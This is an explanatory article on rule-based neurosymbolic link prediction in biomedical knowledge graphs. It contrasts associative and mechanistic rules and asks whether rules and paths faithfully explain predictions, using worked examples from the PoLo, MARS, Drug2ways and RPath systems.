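# Associative and mechanistic rules in neurosymbolic knowledge-graph reasoning, and whether the rules explain the predictions

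## Knowledge graphs, rules and what a faithful explanation is

A knowledge graph is a set of facts written as triples, each of which links two entities by a named relation, as in (insulin, treats, diabetes). When the graph is drawn, the entities are nodes and the relations are labelled arrows, or edges, between them. Knowledge graphs are used in question answering, recommender systems and much of drug discovery, but nearly all of them are incomplete. Link prediction is the task of predicting the missing facts. Given a triple with one entity missing, such as (insulin, treats, ?), a system ranks the entities that might complete it. Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, can be treated as link prediction because a new use is a missing "treats" edge between a drug and a disease.

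Some systems return a reason along with the ranking, either a path through the graph or a general rule that the path fits. For example, a drug may treat a disease because it inhibits a protein that drives the disease. Much of the appeal of such a reason is that researchers can read it and compare it with what they know. But a readable reason need not be the one that produced the answer. Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from two drug-discovery systems. *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2021) introduced PoLo, and *MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor to it. Both systems train an agent to move through the graph one edge at a time, from a drug to an answer.

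### A small graph

The following invented graph has four drugs (A, B, C and D), two proteins (P and Q), two diseases (X and Y) and one side effect (nausea).

| Relation | Triples |
|---|---|
| inhibits | (A, inhibits, P), (B, inhibits, P), (C, inhibits, Q) |
| drives | (P, drives, X), (Q, drives, Y) |
| causes | (A, causes, nausea), (B, causes, nausea), (C, causes, nausea), (D, causes, nausea) |
| treats | (B, treats, X), (D, treats, X), (C, treats, Y) |

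Drug A has no "treats" edge. Suppose A treats X, but nobody has recorded it yet. The query is then (A, treats, ?), and the right answer is X.

A path is a chain of edges. One path from A to X is A –inhibits→ P –drives→ X. Leave out the particular entities, keep their types and the relations, and what remains is the metapath: Drug –inhibits→ Protein –drives→ Disease. A metapath becomes a rule when someone attaches a conclusion to it:

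treats(Drug, Disease) ← inhibits(Drug, Protein) ∧ drives(Protein, Disease)

The part to the right of the arrow is the body, a pattern of triples joined by "∧" (and). The part to the left is the head, the triple that holds, or is likely to hold, whenever the body does. We will call this rule the protein rule.

Edges have a direction, and an agent that could only follow the arrows would get stuck at nausea, which has no outgoing edges. PoLo and MARS therefore use inverse relations, extra edges that let a path run backwards. For (B, causes, nausea) the inverse edge is (nausea, causes⁻¹, B). That opens a second route to the right answer: A –causes→ nausea –causes⁻¹→ B –treats→ X. The matching rule, the side-effect rule, is

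treats(Drug₁, Disease) ← causes(Drug₁, Side effect) ∧ causes(Drug₂, Side effect) ∧ treats(Drug₂, Disease)

The protein rule is mechanistic because its body is a chain of steps through which the drug could produce its effect. The side-effect rule infers the link from something two drugs share, so it is associative.

Real paths look much the same. In an example from DeLong and colleagues, cortisone acetate upregulates the glucocorticoid receptor. This receptor is a protein that interacts with another protein, COX, which participates in inflammation. Their graph includes biological processes such as inflammation but no diseases, so the head of their rule is "the drug induces the process".

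The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it. Not counting inverse edges, nausea has degree 4 and drug A has degree 2. Real graphs are far denser. Hetionet, the biomedical graph on which Liu and colleagues tested PoLo, has 47,031 entities and about 2.25 million edges, and its genes have an average degree of around 123. But the experiment had only 755 known "treats" edges among 1,552 compounds and 137 diseases. A high-degree node lies on many paths whatever it stands for, so a system can score well through degree bias, which means favouring high-degree nodes without using the information about which nodes link to which.

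### Scoring a rule and scoring a ranking

Rule confidence measures how often a rule is right on the graph. It is the number of cases where the body and head both hold, divided by the number where the body holds. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) defines a case as a distinct pair of entities. The body of the protein rule holds for three pairs: (A, X), (B, X) and (C, Y). The graph contains the head, a "treats" edge, for (B, X) and (C, Y) but not for (A, X), so the confidence is 2/3. Drug D is not counted because the graph contains no protein target for it.

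The one apparent failure, (A, X), is the true fact that nobody has recorded. Standard confidence counts every absent triple as a counterexample, although absence from an incomplete graph does not make a triple false. PCA confidence, a variant that Eiter and colleagues also define, counts an absent triple as a counterexample only if the graph lists at least one disease that the drug treats, on the assumption that it then lists all of them. Drug A has no listed disease, so it drops out of the denominator and the protein rule scores 2/2.

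A rule's confidence also depends on what counts as a case. If the two drugs in the side-effect rule must be different, its body holds for seven drug–disease pairs and its head holds for two of them, which gives a confidence of 2/7, or 0.29. But nine paths match the body, because A and C can each reach X through either B or D, so counting paths gives 2/9, or 0.22. Liu and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling 5,000 paths for each rule, so their figures are closer to the path count. On Hetionet, they estimated 0.058 for the side-effect rule and 0.184 for a rule that links a compound to a disease associated with a gene the compound binds. Even a useful rule, then, usually leads to a pair with no recorded treatment. Confidence is calculated from the graph alone, so a high value cannot show that any model uses the rule.

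For the models themselves, researchers score rankings. Take three test queries on a graph the size of Hetionet, and suppose that a system places the right disease at rank 1 for the first drug, rank 4 for the second and rank 20 for the third. Hits@k is the share of queries whose right answer comes in the top k. Here Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is also 1/3, and Hits@10 is 2/3. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one over the rank:

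MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 ≈ 0.43

The two metrics are sensitive to different improvements. If the third answer moves from rank 20 to rank 11, no Hits score changes and MRR rises by little more than 0.01. If the second moves from rank 4 to rank 2, Hits@3 doubles and MRR rises to about 0.52. Papers usually report filtered ranks, which are calculated after removing the other answers known to be correct. For example, a disease in fifth place, below one that the drug is known to treat, has a filtered rank of 4.

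Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, warn against comparing these scores between graphs of different sizes, because random guessing scores higher when there are fewer candidates. It earns an average MRR of 0.75 with two candidate diseases, as in the small graph, but only about 0.04 with 137. Liu and colleagues also report both a standard score, which uses all the paths that the agent finds, and a pruned score, which uses only those that match a listed rule.

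### What "neurosymbolic" covers

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "neurosymbolic" to most systems that combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, including language models that call external programs. On knowledge graphs, the label covers at least three arrangements that bear on explanation. In PoLo and MARS, researchers supply a list of rules, and the agent earns extra reward in training when its path matches one. Other models, such as Neural LP, learn rules by gradient descent, the method neural networks generally use to learn by repeatedly making small adjustments to numerical weights. Still other predictors use no rules to make predictions. They represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute a score for each triple from these embeddings. A separate program then looks for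 rules, paths or facts that could account for the score.

An agent follows the path that it returns, whereas an embedding model follows no path, so a path that appears beside its prediction is a hypothesis about the model. Even the agent's path is only a partial explanation. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that an explanation in symbols can be faithful to the symbolic computation and still leave open how the neural part produced the symbols. Similarly, the path records which edges the agent took, but the reason it took them lies in the weights of a neural network.

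### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They were writing about language processing, but the distinction does not depend on language.

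Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights tend to accompany right answers, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached those answers.

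Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. If a pharmacologist finds a predicted path convincing, that is evidence of plausibility, which may be worth having, but it is little evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models whose design is supposed to make them transparent. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023), like many other papers, describes rule-based methods as inherently interpretable, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's view this claim still needs a test.

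They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than keep proving that it falls short, because an explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose a mismatch. Some tests are simple in principle. One can erase the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. If the explanation can make predictions of its own, as a set of rules can, one can compare them with the model's. Rules are sound, in this sense, if they derive only what the model predicts.

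### Four claims in one sentence

"This rule explains the prediction" can mean at least four things.

1. The model followed the path: it went through these edges on its way to the answer.
2. The prediction depends on the path: without these facts, the answer would drop in the ranking.
3. The rule shaped training: the model would have learned something different if the rule had not been on the list.
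4. The path describes a real mechanism: the drug works in the body by these steps.

The last is about biology, but the other three are about the model, and each is part of what people want from a faithful explanation.

The small graph shows how the path an agent follows, the facts its answer depends on, and the drug's real mechanism can differ. Suppose an agent answers the query (A, treats, ?) with X after walking from A to nausea, from nausea to B, and from B to X. This path is not a mechanism, because A does not treat X by causing nausea. The answer need not depend on the path either. If we delete the fact that A causes nausea and retrain the agent, it may still reach X through protein P and rank it first. Now suppose laboratory work shows that A treats X by inhibiting P. The path through P is then a real mechanism, and a pharmacologist would be pleased to see it displayed beside the answer,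 but the original agent did not follow it.

A prediction can also depend on particular triples when there is no path to follow. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) studies embedding models and defines a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, pushes the predicted answer furthest down the ranking. This definition doesn't consider what the triples mean, and the paper acknowledges that algorithms in the field look for facts that sway a prediction, whether or not those facts would make sense to a user. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, a perspective article on drug repurposing, similarly notes that an influential part of the graph may still have the wrong causal direction or involve the wrong tissue.

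Whether a rule shaped training is the easiest of the four to take for granted, because the researchers put the rule on the list themselves. PoLo shows why it should be tested. Its agent earned extra reward for following any of ten rules, and it followed the side-effect rule most often, in 37.3% of test paths. When DeLong and colleagues retrained PoLo without that rule on the list, the agent still used the same pattern most and ranked diseases about as well, so the reward for the rule probably wasn't what taught it to follow those paths.

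A reasoning shortcut is a way of reaching correct labels through concepts or steps other than the intended ones. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians, and that learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. It stops whenever it should, so high accuracy does not reveal the error. The error surfaces only when someone reuses the system's concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must not hit anyone. A model with a good Hits@10 or MRR can still rely on a reasoning shortcut.

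## Associative rules and mechanistic rules

In the small graph, the side-effect rule and the protein rule both lead from drug A to disease X, so a ranking score cannot distinguish them. The rules differ in the reason for expecting the head to hold when the body does.

### The two kinds in logic

The side-effect rule, which Liu and colleagues put on PoLo's list, is an example of an associative rule. Two drugs may both cause nausea because they act on the same protein, which would be a reason to expect them to share a use. But the rule doesn't include the protein. The path isn't causal either, since a patient who takes one drug doesn't benefit from another drug also causing nausea.

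The rules in MARS are mechanistic. One of them is

induces(Drug, Process) ← upregulates(Drug, Protein₁) ∧ interacts(Protein₁, Protein₂) ∧ participates(Protein₂, Process)

The cortisone acetate path fits this rule, and its steps stand for physical events, each leading to the next. According to DeLong and colleagues, the drug activates the glucocorticoid receptor, which then lowers the activity of COX. This reduces inflammation, which is how the drug treats keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea.

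The rule keeps the order of the events but loses some of their content. The path has only an "interacts" edge between the two proteins, so it omits the fact that the receptor suppresses COX. "Participates" doesn't specify whether COX promotes or prevents inflammation. The head is wrong if read literally, because cortisone acetate reduces inflammation. The prediction counts as correct only if "induces" means something like "affects".

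The same contrast exists outside medicine. Recommending products is also a form of link prediction, and the familiar "people who bought this also bought that" is an associative rule:

buys(Customer₁, Item₂) ← buys(Customer₁, Item₁) ∧ buys(Customer₂, Item₁) ∧ buys(Customer₂, Item₂)

Put drugs in place of customers and biological processes in place of items, and this becomes an associative pattern that DeLong and colleagues observed on their own graph: two drugs that induce one process in common probably induce another. A shop's nearest thing to a mechanistic rule might be that people who buy a printer go on to buy the cartridges it needs:

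buys(Customer, Cartridge) ← buys(Customer, Printer) ∧ needs(Printer, Cartridge)

This rule works for the shop's very first customer. The "also bought" rule needs the records of other customers.

### A test based on the direction of edges

DeLong and colleagues wanted to reward MARS only for mechanistic paths. To filter out associative ones, they excluded metapaths in which a node receives directed edges from nodes of the same type. This excludes the side-effect rule, in which two drugs point at one side effect, and would also exclude the "also bought" rule, in which two customers point at Item₁. "The same type" must mean the same as each other, rather than the same as the receiving node, because the rules they kept include edges from one protein to another.

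They combined this exclusion with a positive requirement, that the path be directed from the drug to the process. On their graph, MoA-net, the positive requirement is enough by itself. MoA-net has only five relations: drugs upregulate or downregulate proteins, proteins interact with each other, proteins participate in processes, and drugs induce processes. Apart from the added inverse edges, no edge leaves a process or enters a drug. A directed path that doesn't use the "induces" edge, which the system predicts, must therefore start with "upregulates" or "downregulates", follow zero or more "interacts" edges and end with "participates". DeLong and colleagues capped paths at four edges, so a path can have zero, one or two interactions. The two possible first steps and three possible lengths give the six metapaths on their list.

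Many of Hetionet's 24 relations aren't causal. The team that built it evaluated 1,206 metapaths between compounds and diseases and identified 27 that helped predict treatments. From these, Liu and colleagues chose the ten that had at most three edges and a positive coefficient in the earlier team's statistical model. The selection was for predictive value, and most of the ten are not mechanisms in the sense used here, although Liu and colleagues describe the 1,206 candidates as corresponding to "various pharmacological efficacy mechanisms". The table applies both parts of the MARS test to the ten, with the arrows as Liu and colleagues print them.

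| Confidence | Body of the rule | Contains "treats" | Two nodes of one type point at the same node | Every edge runs forwards | Kind, judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.446 | Compound –includes⁻¹→ Pharmacologic class –includes→ Compound –treats→ Disease | Yes | No | No | Associative |
| 0.265 | Compound –resembles→ Compound –resembles→ Compound –treats→ Disease | Yes | No | Yes | Associative |
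| 0.184 | Compound –binds→ Gene –associates⁻¹→ Disease | No | No | No | Borderline |
| 0.182 | Compound –resembles→ Compound –treats→ Disease | Yes | No | Yes | Associative |
| 0.169 | Compound –palliates→ Disease –palliates⁻¹→ Compound –treats→ Disease | Yes | Yes | No | Associative |
| 0.143 | Compound –binds→ Gene –binds⁻¹→ Compound –treats→ Disease | Yes | Yes | No | Associative |
| 0.058 | Compound –causes→ Side effect –causes⁻¹→ Compound –treats→ Disease | Yes | Yes | No | Associative |
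| 0.040 | Compound –treats→ Disease –resembles→ Disease | Yes | No | Yes | Associative |
| 0.017 | Compound –resembles→ Compound –binds→ Gene –associates⁻¹→ Disease | No | No | No | Associative |
| 0.004 | Compound –binds→ Gene –expresses⁻¹→ Anatomy –localizes⁻¹→ Disease | No | No | No | Associative |

The exclusion catches only three of the ten rules. It misses the rule about pharmacologic classes, which is purely associative, because the arrows in that rule point from the class to both drugs. Including the predicted edge raises the count to six, because the disease then receives "treats" edges from two compounds in every rule of the form "a related drug treats it".

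Requiring every edge to run forwards works worse. It keeps only three rules, all built from "resembles" and "treats" edges, and none of which includes a gene or protein. It also rejects the rule closest to a mechanism, in which the compound binds a gene associated with the disease, only because Hetionet stores "associates" as an edge from the disease to the gene. Edge direction is a good guide to mechanism only on a graph like MoA-net, where most edges represent physical or causal influence.

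For PoLo's list, the "treats" edge is a better sign. Seven of the ten rule bodies contain one, and each of these rules extends a known treatment to a similar drug or a similar disease. Of the other three, one begins by replacing the compound with a similar one, one requires only that the compound bind a gene that is active in a part of the body where the disease occurs, and the last is the borderline rule.

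### Why confidence does not separate the kinds

The confidence scores in the table do not separate associative rules from mechanistic ones either. The rule about pharmacologic classes has the highest score. The borderline rule (0.184) scores almost the same as the rule that one compound resembles another (0.182).

This is to be expected, because confidence measures only how often the head holds when the body does. In *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, DeLong, Fernández Mir and colleagues (2023) point out that rules mined directly from a graph rest on patterns of association in the graph rather than in the domain it describes. For example, in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain*, Gema, Grabarczyk and colleagues (2023) ran AnyBURL, a rule-mining program, on a biomedical graph called BioKG. One rule it returned was that a drug associated with tachycardia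 (a fast heartbeat) is also associated with hypotension (low blood pressure). The body held in 238 cases and the head held in 150 of those, a confidence of 63%. That is higher than any score on PoLo's list, although the graphs and the procedures differ. The figure would be the same whether low blood pressure made the heart race, the drugs caused the two conditions separately, or the source databases tended to list them together.

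Scoring rules by confidence can even penalize mechanistic ones. MoA-net has 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 processes. On average, a drug has about 13 edges to proteins, and a protein has about nine outgoing interactions and about 0.5 edges to processes. If these edges were spread evenly, around six four-edge mechanistic paths would connect each drug to each process. Only 1,622 of the 25,800 drug-process pairs, or 6%, have a recorded "induces" edge. A rule whose body holds for most pairs therefore can't have a confidence far above 6%, even if the paths include every drug's true mechanism.

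### Hard cases

The borderline rule looks very much like the protein rule from the small graph:

treats(Compound, Disease) ← binds(Compound, Gene) ∧ associates(Disease, Gene)

The rule's first step is mechanistic, since the compound physically binds the protein that the gene encodes. The second step is associative, because it records only a correlation. A gene may be associated with a disease because it helps to cause the disease, because the disease changes the gene's activity, or because both depend on something else. If the gene only responds to the disease, a drug aimed at it might do nothing for the patient, but the body of the rule would still hold. The rule therefore describes a candidate mechanism only where there is separate evidence that the gene drives the disease. In the small graph, the "drives" edge stipulated this.

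Protein interactions raise a different problem, because an "interacts" edge shows that two proteins interact but not which one influences the other. These edges make up about 90% of the edges in MoA-net. The 2023 survey by DeLong and colleagues contrasts "activates" with "binds". In one signalling chain, the protein Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, so it is reasonable to infer that Raf increases the activity of ERK. But if one protein binds a second and the second binds a third, the first may have no effect on the third. MARS's longest rules contain two "interacts" edges in a row, so they are weaker evidence of a mechanism than their arrows suggest.

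If an "interacts" edge counts as pointing both ways, the MARS exclusion also applies to these rules, because the middle protein then receives edges from a protein on either side. Likewise, if "resembles" counts as two-way, the exclusion would apply to the rule on PoLo's list with two "resembles" edges, but not to the rule with one. In some graphs, the order of a triple is mostly a convention. For example, Gema and colleagues point out that BioKG does not explicitly track direction. Its drug–protein entries always list the drug first.

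The last difficulty is the missing sign, which would show whether each step activates or inhibits the next. This matters a great deal to someone looking for a treatment. Two of MARS's six rules have the same head and differ only in whether the drug upregulates or downregulates the first protein. In the cortisone example, a drug that suppressed the glucocorticoid receptor could fit a rule with the same conclusion about inflammation, although one would expect the opposite effect.

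### Signed causal paths

Some methods avoid the problem by requiring a sign on every edge. Rivas-Barragan, Mubeen and colleagues (2020), in *Drug2ways*, label each edge +1 if it activates and −1 if it inhibits, and define the effect of a path as the product of its labels. For cortisone acetate, the drug activates the receptor (+1), the receptor inhibits COX (−1) and COX promotes inflammation (+1):

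(+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1

The drug therefore inhibits inflammation, which is the conclusion that the unsigned rule could not express.

Most drugs and diseases have many paths between them, and the signs disagree. Drug2ways counts all the paths up to a maximum length and calculates the share that are inhibitory:

relative inhibition = number of inhibitory paths / number of all paths

Rivas-Barragan and colleagues repeated the count for seven maximum path lengths and selected the drug-disease pairs in which the drug was predicted to inhibit the disease at all seven. On their own network, when they allowed paths to revisit nodes, they found 53 such pairs, of which 20 (38%) had been in clinical trials. Among pairs picked at random, the figure would have been about 4%. On a second network, OpenBioLink, no pair met this criterion. When they required only six of the seven lengths, they found four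 pairs, two of which had been in trials.

The weak point is the final edge, which links a protein to a disease. Good data on whether a protein promotes or prevents a disease were not available, so Rivas-Barragan and colleagues labelled every protein–disease association as activating, an assumption they call strong and acknowledge may be wrong. They then found that clinically tested drug–disease pairs were also common among the pairs in which the drug was consistently predicted to activate the disease. They explain this by saying that the assumed sign was wrong in those cases. That may be right, but the same result would appear if how well a drug is connected to the disease's proteins mattered more than whether the path is inhibitory.

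Domingo-Fernández, Gadiya and colleagues (2022), in *Causal reasoning over knowledge graphs leveraging drug-perturbed and disease-specific transcriptomic signatures*, added a check against experimental data. Their method, RPath, also requires a sign on every step, and uses the signs to infer whether each protein on the path should become more or less active. It compares these predictions with measurements of which genes cells turn up or down after exposure to the drug, and then with the same kind of measurements from the disease, which should show the opposite pattern. RPath selects a drug if at least one path meets both conditions, allowing one missing or contradictory measurement.

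In RPath's best result, four of the five pairs it selected had been in clinical trials, compared with 17% expected by chance. But it selected only one to 11 pairs in each of eight analyses, and in one analysis the only selected pair had not been in a trial. A pair also counted as a success if it had been in a trial, whatever the trial's outcome. RPath's approach seems sounder than counting arrows, because a path must agree with data from outside the graph, but there is still little evidence that it finds better drugs.

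### Are associative rules useful?

DeLong and colleagues object to associative rules for two reasons. First, such rules by definition cannot represent a drug's mechanism of action. Second, information about side effects and indications (the conditions a drug is approved to treat) emerges during or after clinical trials, so a rule that needs it may help to repurpose an approved drug but is of little use for a new compound. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Neurosymbolic AI Reveals Biases and Limitations in ML-Driven Drug Discovery*, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues had already debated when "guilt-by-association" patterns help with predictions about novel compounds.

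There is a good case for using associative reasoning with approved drugs. Liu and colleagues used PoLo to look for new uses of sorafenib, which treats liver, kidney and thyroid cancer. PoLo's top predictions included pancreatic, breast and blood cancers. They considered these predictions sensible because sorafenib already treats other cancers, which is a reasonable argument but also an associative one. They also found 16 clinical studies of sorafenib for pancreatic cancer, 33 for breast cancer and six for blood cancers. A registered study shows that specialists thought the idea worth testing, though not that the drug works. Someone who wants a shortlist to test in the laboratory may not care whether the path behind each prediction describes a mechanism.

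The objection about new compounds is correct for only some associative rules. On PoLo's list, three rules start from a compound's side effect, a disease it palliates or a disease it treats, which only experience with patients would reveal. A fourth needs the compound's pharmacologic class, which may not have been assigned yet. The other six start with "binds" or "resembles", relations that a laboratory can establish before any trial. For example, the rule that a compound treats whatever a similar compound treats can apply to a molecule that no patient has ever taken, because only the similar compound needs a known treatment. However, the rule can't explain how the molecule would work.

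Biologists who study gene networks have argued about whether associative rules succeed because of the associations. Their principle of "guilt by association" is that genes that interact, or are active together, are likely to share a function. *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks* (Wolfe, Kohane and Butte, 2005) examined a large and varied collection of gene-activity data and supported the principle.

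Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, offered a less favorable explanation for the success of guilt by association. Some genes have many known functions, and a program that assigns any given function to those genes first will often be right. They found that a gene's degree of multifunctionality alone predicted its functions very well, and they obtained high-quality predictions from data with no information about which genes interact. If predictions can be good without the associations, their accuracy is poor evidence for guilt by association.

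Gillis and Pavlidis went further in their next paper, *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (2012), which reported that the functional information in a gene network is typically concentrated in very few interactions, whose properties do not reliably carry over to the rest. Some associations are still useful, but a good average score is weak evidence about any particular one, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an association to explain a single prediction. Researchers can now at least check for this problem. *State of the interactomes*, an evaluation of molecular networks, compares guilt-by-association predictions with a baseline that ranks genes by their degree alone.

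This criticism also applies in part to mechanistic rules. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis and Gillis (2013) attribute part of the difficulty to researchers' reliance on standard annotations such as the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and proteins do. MoA-net takes its "participates" edges from Gene Ontology annotations. Domingo-Fernández and colleagues warn that graphs of protein interactions favour well-studied proteins. A mechanistic path may therefore pass through a protein partly because many laboratories have studied it.

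A method that uses causal chains can still depend on known treatments. *Pathway-based drug repositioning using causal inference* describes a network of chains from drugs to diseases through proteins and pathways, but estimates the likelihood of each edge from known drug–disease treatments. The path would look mechanistic to a reader, but its weight comes from the same records that an associative rule uses.

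### What a directed path leaves open

A path from a drug to a disease may not be the reason the drug works, even if every edge has a direction and a well-supported sign and the signs multiply to −1.

Directed paths from drugs to diseases or phenotypes (observable traits) are easy to find. Rivas-Barragan and colleagues looked at cystic fibrosis and seven related phenotypes in a network with 671 clinically tested drugs. Only 55 of the drugs had a path of at most two edges to at least one of these targets. This rose to 539 with a limit of four edges and to 626, or 93% of the drugs, with a limit of eight. It is hard to believe that nearly all these drugs have a meaningful effect on cystic fibrosis or its symptoms.

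The edges of a path also come from different experiments. Tissues differ in the proteins they make, as DeLong and colleagues explain, and some molecular functions occur only in one part of the cell, such as the nucleus. A path could join an interaction from liver cells to one from neurons, although no cell contains both. In a signalling cascade, a protein may interact with the next one only after an upstream molecule has contacted it. A list of separate triples cannot express that condition. RPath's comparison with gene activity removes some paths that do not fit the setting, but it would miss a change that affects only the protein. Checking the remaining paths against published papers is not a fully independent test, because the individual interactions also came from the literature, as Domingo-Fernández and colleagues note.

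A path labeled only with +1 and −1 also leaves out reaction rates and the strength of each effect, which Rivas-Barragan and colleagues list among the limits of their method. In their count, a strong inhibitory path and a barely detectable activating path cancel out, although they would not cancel out in a patient.

Even if every step on the path happens, the path may not be how the drug works. To show that cortisone acetate reduces inflammation *through* COX, an experimenter would have to prevent the drug from affecting COX and see whether inflammation still fell. If it fell just as much, the path would not explain the treatment.

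## How a path-walking agent is trained with rules

PoLo's agent is a modified version of MINERVA, which Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017). Earlier path-based systems mostly worked on pairs of entities, so they could check a proposed fact such as (insulin, treats, diabetes) but could not easily answer (insulin, treats, ?). MINERVA starts at one entity and has to find the other. PoLo keeps this design but changes the reward, and MARS uses PoLo's agent.

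### One walk through the graph

Suppose the agent is training on a known fact from the small graph, that drug B treats disease X. It starts at B. Its inputs include the starting drug and the current node, but not the answer, X. Training must also hide the "treats" edge from B to X, because otherwise the agent could reach X in one step.

At each node, the agent follows one of the outgoing edges, including the inverse ones, or stays where it is. From B it can go to protein P, go to nausea, or stay. Staying is an option because every walk has a fixed number of steps, three in PoLo and four in MARS. If the agent reaches X through P in two steps, it can spend the third step at X. Staying adds nothing to the path, so this walk still matches the two-edge protein rule. Das and colleagues added the inverse edges partly to let the agent reverse a bad step. MARS offers the agent at most 150 edges per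 node, so some edges may be unavailable at very busy nodes.

A neural network makes the choice. Each entity and each relation has an embedding, and training adjusts these embeddings along with the network's other weights. After each step, an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, takes in the embeddings of the relation just crossed and the node reached. It uses them to update a list of numbers, h, that summarizes the walk so far. A second network combines h with the embedding of the current node, e:

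v = W₂ ReLU(W₁[h; e])

Here [h; e] is the two lists joined end to end, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For each available edge, the list [r; e′] joins the embedding of the edge's relation to the embedding of the node the edge leads to. The edge's score is the dot product of [r; e′] and v, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

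The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If the edge to P scores 1, the edge to nausea scores 2 and staying scores 0, their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. During training the agent picks its next step at random according to these probabilities, so it goes to P about a quarter of the time. The policy is the whole learned function that turns the history of the walk into probabilities for the next step.

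The history matters more on some graphs than others. When Das and colleagues removed it, so that the agent chose each step using only the current node and the query, Hits@1 fell by 27 percentage points on a graph of family relationships. On FB15k-237, a benchmark of general knowledge, Hits@10 fell from 0.456 to 0.408.

### The reward

MINERVA's agent earns 1 if it ends the walk at the right answer and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues saw two problems with this. The agent gets little guidance on a dense graph, and it sometimes reaches the right answer by a spurious route, which training then reinforces. PoLo adds a bonus for paths that match a listed rule:

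R = 1[hit] + bλ Σ s(M)·1[path matches M]

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over the listed rule bodies M, and s(M) is the rule's score, for which Liu and colleagues used the rule's estimated confidence. A path has only one metapath, so it can receive at most one bonus. The number λ sets the size of the bonuses, and setting λ = 0 gives MINERVA.

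The factor b determines when the agent gets the bonus. If b = 1, it gets the bonus for any path that matches a rule, even if the answer is wrong. If b = 1[hit], it gets the bonus only when the answer is right. The table shows the rewards for λ = 5, the largest value that Liu and colleagues tried.

| Walk | Reward if b = 1[hit] | Reward if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, pharmacologic-class rule (0.446) | 1 + 5 × 0.446 = 3.23 | 3.23 |
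| Right answer, side-effect rule (0.058) | 1 + 5 × 0.058 = 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Right answer, no listed rule | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, pharmacologic-class rule | 0 | 2.23 |
| Wrong answer, side-effect rule | 0 | 0.29 |
| Wrong answer, no listed rule | 0 | 0 |

With b = 1, the agent receives more than twice as much reward for a wrong answer reached by the pharmacologic-class rule as for a right answer reached by no rule. It could therefore collect a large reward by following the rule, whether or not the answer is right. Liu and colleagues tried both settings of b when searching for the best configuration. *Integrating Logical Rules Into Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning for Drug Repurposing* (2020), by Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues, describes an earlier workshop version of PoLo that gave the bonus only after a right answer. MARS does the same.

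With b = 1[hit], a rule's average reward is its reward per hit multiplied by its hit rate. At λ = 5, the pharmacologic-class rule has a higher average reward than the side-effect rule only if it hits more than about 40% as often (1.29/3.23). A large bonus therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer a rule. PoLo's agent followed the side-effect rule most, although that rule has one of the smaller bonuses.

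### From rewards to a policy

PoLo and MINERVA learn from these rewards with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each training example, PoLo's agent takes 30 walks. The algorithm compares the reward from each walk with a baseline, which is a moving average of recent rewards, and adjusts the weights:

change in weights ∝ (R − baseline) × ∇ log(probability of the walk)

The gradient (∇) gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the walk more probable. Training makes a walk more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if its reward is below it.

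Suppose the agent walks from B to P to X and stays there, earning a reward of 1 when the baseline is 0.4. For simplicity, assume that training adjusts the three scores at B directly, with a learning rate of 0.5. The score for going to P rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.24), from 1 to 1.23. The score for nausea falls from 2 to 1.80, and the score for staying falls slightly. The probability of going to P rises from 0.24 to 0.33. If the walk had earned 3.23, these score changes would have been almost five times as large.

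In practice, training adjusts weights that all the nodes share, so a walk from B also changes what the agent does at A. This is how the agent learns to handle drugs with no recorded use, but unhelpful behaviour learned on a few drugs can also spread to the others. Because the reward comes only at the end of a walk, training reinforces a pointless detour on the way to a right answer along with the useful steps. Das and colleagues also included an entropy term, which favours policies that spread their probability over more edges, to encourage the agent to try a variety of paths.

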